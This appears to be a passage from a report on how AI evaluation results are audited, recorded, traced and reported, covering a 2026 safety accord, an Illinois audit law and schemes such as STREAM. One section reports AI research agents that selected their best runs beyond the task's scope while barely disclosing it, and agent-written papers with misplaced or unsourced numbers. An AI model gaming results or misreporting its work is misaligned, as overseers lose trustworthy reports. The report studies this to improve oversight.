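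The accord that six companies signed at the White House on 29 September also calls for outside checks. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary. Under the accord, each company monitors its models, has an internal team check the monitoring, works with an external auditor or evaluator, and appoints an independent board committee to oversee the rest.

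Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that the accord doesn't establish a common auditor or require a particular testing method, so two companies could pass very different audits. The auditors assess whether a company's safety controls work, so a successful audit wouldn't confirm the company's benchmark scores. They report to a committee of the company's own board.

The accord left the timing open, but the companies agreed on dates at a meeting with officials on 3 December. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, they are to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027. The board committees "will aim" to meet by 31 January as well.

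Illinois has gone further by requiring annual independent audits from 1 January 2028, under a law signed on 6 July 2026. The law covers developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. CBS News' *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark artificial intelligence accountability bill* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic supported the bill, and that lawmakers delayed its start from 2027 to 2028. Penalties can reach $3 million per violation, or at most 0.6% of a covered developer's annual revenue.

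Lawyers' accounts of the Illinois law differ on whether state authorities receive the full audit reports. National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* says that the state's emergency management agency and attorney general do, while the public gets redacted summaries. Hunton's *Illinois Governor Signs Frontier AI Model Law* says that the authorities also get summarised and redacted versions. If the first account is correct, officials could examine evidence that the public can't see, which would partly answer the objection to METR's redacted report.

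TechNet, an industry group, objected that private auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards. The bill's sponsor in the Illinois House, Daniel Didech, replied that specialist firms and large accounting firms could do the audits. TechNet has a point about standards, because the auditors will check whether each developer follows a safety framework it wrote itself. The law lists the subjects a framework must cover, but a developer that promises little on each will find its audit easier to pass.

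## Records and reporting rules that let others check a count

Auditors and anyone else checking an AI test depend on the records the testers kept. If the testers didn't record how many runs crashed, an auditor can't find out a year later. Testers have to make some of these records before the test starts.

### Registering the plan before the test

Before running a preregistered test, the testers write down the tasks, the number of runs, the rules for excluding runs and the analysis they will do. They deposit a dated copy of this plan somewhere they can't change it, such as a public registry. In the made-up test of 100 programming tasks, the engineers would have had to decide in advance whether crashed runs count as failures. They could still have published either 66.5% or 70%, but they couldn't have chosen after seeing both.

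Planning an evaluation takes time, and the plan may still need to change. If testers discover a broken task partway through, they should fix it, date and explain the change, and report the score with and without the fix.

A registered plan doesn't oblige anyone to publish the result. A developer could register ten tests and announce only the best three. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) warns that preregistration gives weak protection against selective reporting unless researchers also disclose the outcomes. A registry that lists unpublished tests would help, but it wouldn't reveal trial runs the developer made before registering.

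Preregistration seems to be rare in AI testing. The database that Reuel and colleagues built has a field for a link to a preregistered plan, and the field is empty for every benchmark. Some benchmarks may have plans that the database doesn't link to.

### Keeping logs and exact versions

During the test, the harness can automatically record the instructions, every action and its result, any errors, the cost, and the exact versions of the model, harness and tasks. Numbering each run when it starts also helps. If the published results jump from run 211 to run 215, readers can ask what happened to the three in between.

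Recording exact model versions prevents mix-ups such as the one between the two models called o3. The version of the test matters too. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, describe a test of troubleshooting in virology laboratories. OpenAI used an early version in which the model picks one correct answer, and both o3 and the older o1 scored 59%. SecureBio, which built the test, later ran it in a harder format that requires finding all the correct answers, and o3 scored 44% while o1 scored 35%. Because OpenAI's report named the easier format, readers can see why the first comparison may have hidden o3's progress.

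Logs also show how testers used a time budget. Zhang and colleagues point out that the human "32-hour" result on RE-Bench, a set of research-engineering tasks, is the best of four separate eight-hour attempts, so it isn't directly comparable to an AI system's single 32-hour run.

Complete records can be huge. In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) tried to analyse the working files behind 135 papers written by AI agents. Sixteen sets of files exceeded the study's 10 GB storage limit, and another 15 took too long to process.

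The people who run a test also control its logs and could delete the embarrassing ones. Publishing a hash of each log immediately would let others detect later changes, but it would not reveal a log that the testers never declared.

### Publishing every run and reading the transcripts

Testers can publish one line per run, giving the task, settings, outcome and reason for any exclusion. Readers can then recalculate the score under other rules, work out a proper margin of error and compare two systems task by task.

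Checking a count is easier if everyone uses the same format. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) proposes one, along with a public repository of results. According to Reuel and colleagues, the format can hold both overall scores and results for individual questions, and converters translate the output of three existing testing tools into it. A shared format doesn't guarantee consistent names, though. The same model may appear as "gpt-4", "gpt-4-0613" and "OpenAI GPT-4", and someone has to match these before counting how many parties tested it.

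Run-level results show which runs passed, but readers need transcripts to see how. Alfaqeeh and colleagues describe a 2026 case study by Owen in which AI research agents trained many nearly identical models and submitted the best result for each dataset. The agents mentioned this selection only in passing or not at all, but their transcripts show they knew about it. Little of the claimed improvement remained without the selection that exceeded the task's scope.

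Reading 400 transcripts at 15 minutes each would take 100 hours. Reading a random sample of 60 would take 15 hours, and if 20 of the 400 runs have a problem, the sample will miss all of them only about 4% of the time. But it will include only about three of the 20 on average, which is enough to reveal that a problem exists but not to correct the score. Reviewers can give the remaining transcripts to a language model, as AISI does with its cheating monitor, but the model will make mistakes too.

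For a transcript review to be useful, the sample should include successful runs, and the reviewers should follow written instructions and publish how many transcripts they read. Even a careful review can't show whether an answer came from the model's training data.

### Tracing a printed number to its run

Errors can also enter when numbers are copied from the results file into the published paper. The paper by Reuel and colleagues gives 101,843 results in its summary and 101,955 in its main text, and 10 interviews in one place and 12 in another. These differences don't affect its conclusions. A program that copies every number from the results file, along with the run's identifier, would prevent most such errors. It takes some work to set up, and it also copies any mistakes in the run itself.

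Alfaqeeh and colleagues studied this problem in papers written by AI agents, where there may be no human who remembers the experiments. They used the Into the Unknown benchmark, in which nine agents each tried to write follow-ups to the same 15 scientific papers. GPT-6 Astra had judged each of the 135 submissions four times, and only 21 had passed its integrity check. Most failures were mismatches between the paper and the work behind it. The code and the paper disagreed in 52% of the relevant checks, and numbers failed 38% of the traceability checks. Results written directly into the code turned up in only 1%.

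The researchers then checked 256 numbers from 18 submissions by hand. They set aside 45 that were settings or extraction errors, and sorted the other 211 like this:

| What the agent's files showed | Numbers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The number belongs to the result described | 158 | 75% |
| The number belongs to a different result | 47 | 22% |
| The number has no source in the files | 6 | 3% |

The sample deliberately included extra numbers that an automatic checker had certified, so errors are probably more common among all the papers' numbers than in the sample. After weighting, the estimated share of errors is about a quarter in one part of the sample and a third in the other.

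Of the 53 unsupported numbers, 47 were real numbers in the wrong place. Adjusting for the way the sample was drawn reduces that share from 89% to 81%. One paper gave a standard deviation as if it were an average error, and another credited the agent's new method with the baseline's score. In a third, a "multiplier" of 1.57 matched only a recorded step time of 1.57 seconds. The other six numbers had no source. An agent may have invented them, or calculated them without saving the results.

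Searching the files for a printed number doesn't catch these errors, since most of the wrong numbers do appear somewhere. In the study, a simple search accepted 87 to 95% of the unsupported numbers. The researchers therefore built a checker that also compares the words around the number in the paper with the label beside it in the results file:

score = shared words / √(distinct words in both × words in the paper's context)

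If the paper's context and the label each have four relevant words and share two, there are six distinct words in total, and the score is 2/√(6 × 4), or about 0.41. The checker requires at least 0.12. It then repeats the comparison with up to ten slightly different numbers, such as 0.4585 instead of 0.4583, and certifies the original only if it scores higher than all of them. This guards against chance matches in files full of similar numbers.

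One paper reported a result of 0.1000, a number that appeared 24 times in the agent's files. The best match was a configuration setting, which scored 0.11, so the checker correctly did not certify the result.

The checker certified 85 of the 211 numbers, and human reviewers agreed with 78 of those (92%). Because certified numbers were overrepresented in the sample, the researchers estimate that the checker would certify only 23% of all the numbers in such papers. Most of the uncertified numbers were traceable too (57% in one part of the sample and 72% in the other), so a missing certificate is weak evidence that a number can't be traced.

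Claude Opus 5.5, given the same evidence as the human reviewers, recognised 95% of the traceable numbers, but it also accepted 19 of the 53 unsupported ones, compared with 7 for the checker. The two methods work well together. Among the numbers that the researchers hadn't used for tuning, they agreed in accepting 52, and 51 of those were traceable.

The researchers also ran the checker on 99 whole submissions. It certified 76% of GPT-6 Astra's numbers and 63% of GPT-5.6 Sol's, but only 8 to 17% for each of the other seven agents. The researchers conclude that the OpenAI agents' numbers are more traceable, because in the hand-checked sample the checker recognised about half of the traceable numbers both for Sol and for the other agents. That argument is weak because they drew about 40% of each agent's sample from certified numbers, which makes those rates more similar. If 92% of Astra's certified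 numbers are in fact traceable, the checker recognised at least 70% of its traceable numbers, compared with about a third overall. Some of the gap in certification rates may therefore come from how easily the checker can read each agent's files.

A certificate doesn't show that the experiment was any good, only that the number came from it.

### What the reporting schemes ask for

The schemes differ mainly in the kind of test they cover. Evaluation Cards, a system by Reuel and colleagues, covers published benchmark results in general. It combines information about the benchmark, the test run and the model into one record, and traces each score to a specific part of a benchmark and a scoring rule. For example, "GPT-5 achieves 0.994 on MATH" refers to its accuracy on the advanced part of MATH-500, as reported by Artificial Analysis.

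Each card shows whether the record has the basic settings for a re-run, how much of the documentation exists, who reported the score, and whether scores from different reporters or set-ups differ by more than 5%. The cards give no grades. A summary view presents this information in plain language for policymakers, and a research view lists the missing settings.

STREAM is a checklist for reporting results from chemical and biological benchmarks, which test whether a model could help someone make a weapon. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) lists 28 criteria covering the danger being tested, the construction and grading of the test, the instructions and tools given to the model, its results, a comparison with people, and the conclusions. A report should include, for instance, what result would prove its conclusion wrong and whether the developer wrote that down beforehand.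 Assessors mark each criterion as satisfied, partly satisfied or not satisfied. They rate only the reporting, so a report on a badly designed test could satisfy every criterion.

Randomised trials need different rules because they measure how much AI helps people. Researchers randomly assign some participants to use an AI system and the others to work without it, then compare the results. Suppose 60% succeed with the system and 40% without it. If a quarter of the second group secretly uses the system, that group's success rate rises to 45%, and the measured benefit falls from 20 points to 15.

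The 33 guidelines in *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* include monitoring who uses AI and keeping the same model version throughout. They divide openness into four levels. Researchers first disclose what they did, then share the data and code, and then have an independent party confirm that the files are complete and the code works. At the fourth level, other people repeat the analysis, try different reasonable analyses or run the trial again. Their results can differ. In the social and behavioural sciences, 74% of reanalyses reached the same broad conclusion as the original study, but only 34% closely matched its numbers.

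The guidelines also recommend stronger statistical evidence for new claims. A trial of an AI system that has no effect should have a one-in-200 chance of appearing to show one, instead of the usual one in 20. To keep an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, researchers would need about 70% more participants. Nobody has tested whether following the guidelines improves trials.

NIST's voluntary draft guidance, published in January 2026, covers automated benchmarks. It follows the order of a test, from setting objectives and choosing benchmarks to running them and analysing and reporting the results. In November, NIST opened a second draft for comment, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). Uplift is the improvement in what people can do with AI's help. NAAIMES (2026), the network of nine countries and the European Union, leaves tests of agents outside the scope of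 its guidance and refers readers to NIST's benchmark draft and an example protocol from METR, among others.

### How many published results meet them

Reuel and colleagues looked at results for 50,461 combinations of a model, a benchmark and a scoring method, and 96.5% lacked at least one setting needed for a re-run. The maximum length of the model's answer was missing from 95.6% and the temperature from 93.9%. Every record for agent benchmarks lacked the evaluation plan and the limits on the run. The typical benchmark had 10.7% of the documentation the cards ask for.

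Some of these records come from leaderboards, so a setting that a developer mentioned only in a long report may count as missing. The figures cover only the collected records, and developers may have published somewhat more.

Scores also differed between organisations, by more than the 5% threshold in 94 (52%) of 181 groups of comparable results. But the threshold is not adjusted for chance, which can easily produce a gap that large on a benchmark of 100 tasks.

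Reed and colleagues applied STREAM to the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Some of the 28 criteria are alternatives, such as those for human and automatic grading, which apparently explains why they count 23. At least one report partly met 16 of these, and 8 were fully met somewhere. This combines the best parts of all three reports, and each report did much worse by itself:

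| Report | Criteria at least partly met, for its best-documented test |
|---|---|
| o3 | 11 of 20 that applied |
| Claude Opus 4 | 11 of 23 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5 of 19 |

No report met the other seven criteria. None gave an example question, the full details of how the testers got the model's best performance, or a specific result that would overturn the report's conclusions.

All three reports came out before STREAM, so the companies weren't ignoring it. The reports were also among the most open at the time, and the typical report was probably worse. The three assessors had helped write STREAM, but they let the companies comment on the assessments before finishing them.

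### "Model X solves 80% of benchmark Y" in full

A complete statement of this result, with made-up details, could look like this:

| Item | Complete statement |
|---|---|
| Model | Model X, version of 3 March, at high reasoning effort |
| Set-up | Harness H 2.4, no internet, normal safeguards, no fallback model and no human help |
| Budget | At most $20 and two hours per run |
| Benchmark | All 200 tasks of version 2.1, of which 150 were public before the model's training ended |
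| "Solves" | Passes every hidden software test; people checked 50 passes and found 2 wrong |
| "80%" | 640 of 800 runs, from four runs of each task |
| Margin of error | 75% to 85% for similar tasks (95% confidence interval) |
| Reliability | 180 tasks passed at least once, 132 passed all four times |
| Crashes | 20 runs, counted as failures; 82.1% without them |
| Cheating | 12 runs, counted as failures; 81.5% if counted as successes |
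| Records | Plan registered on 10 March, before the test; results of all 800 runs published |
| Confirmation | The developer ran the test; an outside evaluator reran 50 tasks and got 78% |

A launch post could summarize the results and link to the full table: "Model X passed 640 of 800 runs (80%) on 200 programming tasks, in our own test. An outside evaluator got 78% on 50 of the tasks."

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* has a similar template for trials. Filled in with made-up numbers, it might read: "Among 400 biology students, access to Model X for a week raised the share who completed a laboratory plan by 15 percentage points (95% confidence interval 5 to 25), compared with internet search alone. Applying this to other people or tasks requires more evidence." A claim that doesn't fit this form probably goes beyond what the trial measured.

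### Openness and secret tasks

Publishing everything can ruin a benchmark, because a transcript contains the question and often the answer, and developers may train on it, deliberately or by accident. A transcript from a chemical or biological test could also help someone make a weapon. But outsiders can't check private tasks for errors, and even the experts who wrote FrontierMath's mostly private problems missed many errors in them.

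A private test set, such as the one in NIST's programme of blind tests, protects the questions. In October 2026, Scale AI released results for DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions it developed with NIST's centre for AI standards. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reports that Scale tested about 30 models, which answered roughly half the questions correctly on average, and that the best answered about 67% correctly. Scale says it keeps the questions private so that people can trust the results.

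Keeping the questions private makes it less likely that a model has seen them, but it doesn't show that the answer key is right. Scale also describes DualChem as a way to study how much a model helps a novice, but questions put to a model measure only its answers. Measuring the help would require a trial with people.

A developer can show what a private test is like without publishing all of it. Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4 included a private set of 33 questions about biological weapons. Reed and colleagues complain that readers can't tell whether these questions require planning or just recalling facts. They suggest publishing a single example, with dangerous details removed if necessary. One question would show roughly what kind of test it is, though the developer could choose an unrepresentative one.

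When details have to stay secret, McCaslin and colleagues recommend giving them to an independent third party, such as a government institute, and printing that party's statement in the report. Testers can also share logs with a few outsiders, who can check for cheating and faulty grading. Everyone else then has to trust those outsiders, as with METR's redacted report on Anthropic.

Testers can also publish a hash of the private tasks before the test and release the tasks once a newer set replaces them. Anyone could then confirm that the tasks hadn't changed and check them for errors, though perhaps years after people had acted on the scores.

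Evaluators can publish much of a count from the start without revealing the questions. A table that identifies tasks only by number can still show every run, crash, exclusion and cost, so protecting the tasks is a poor reason to publish only a percentage.
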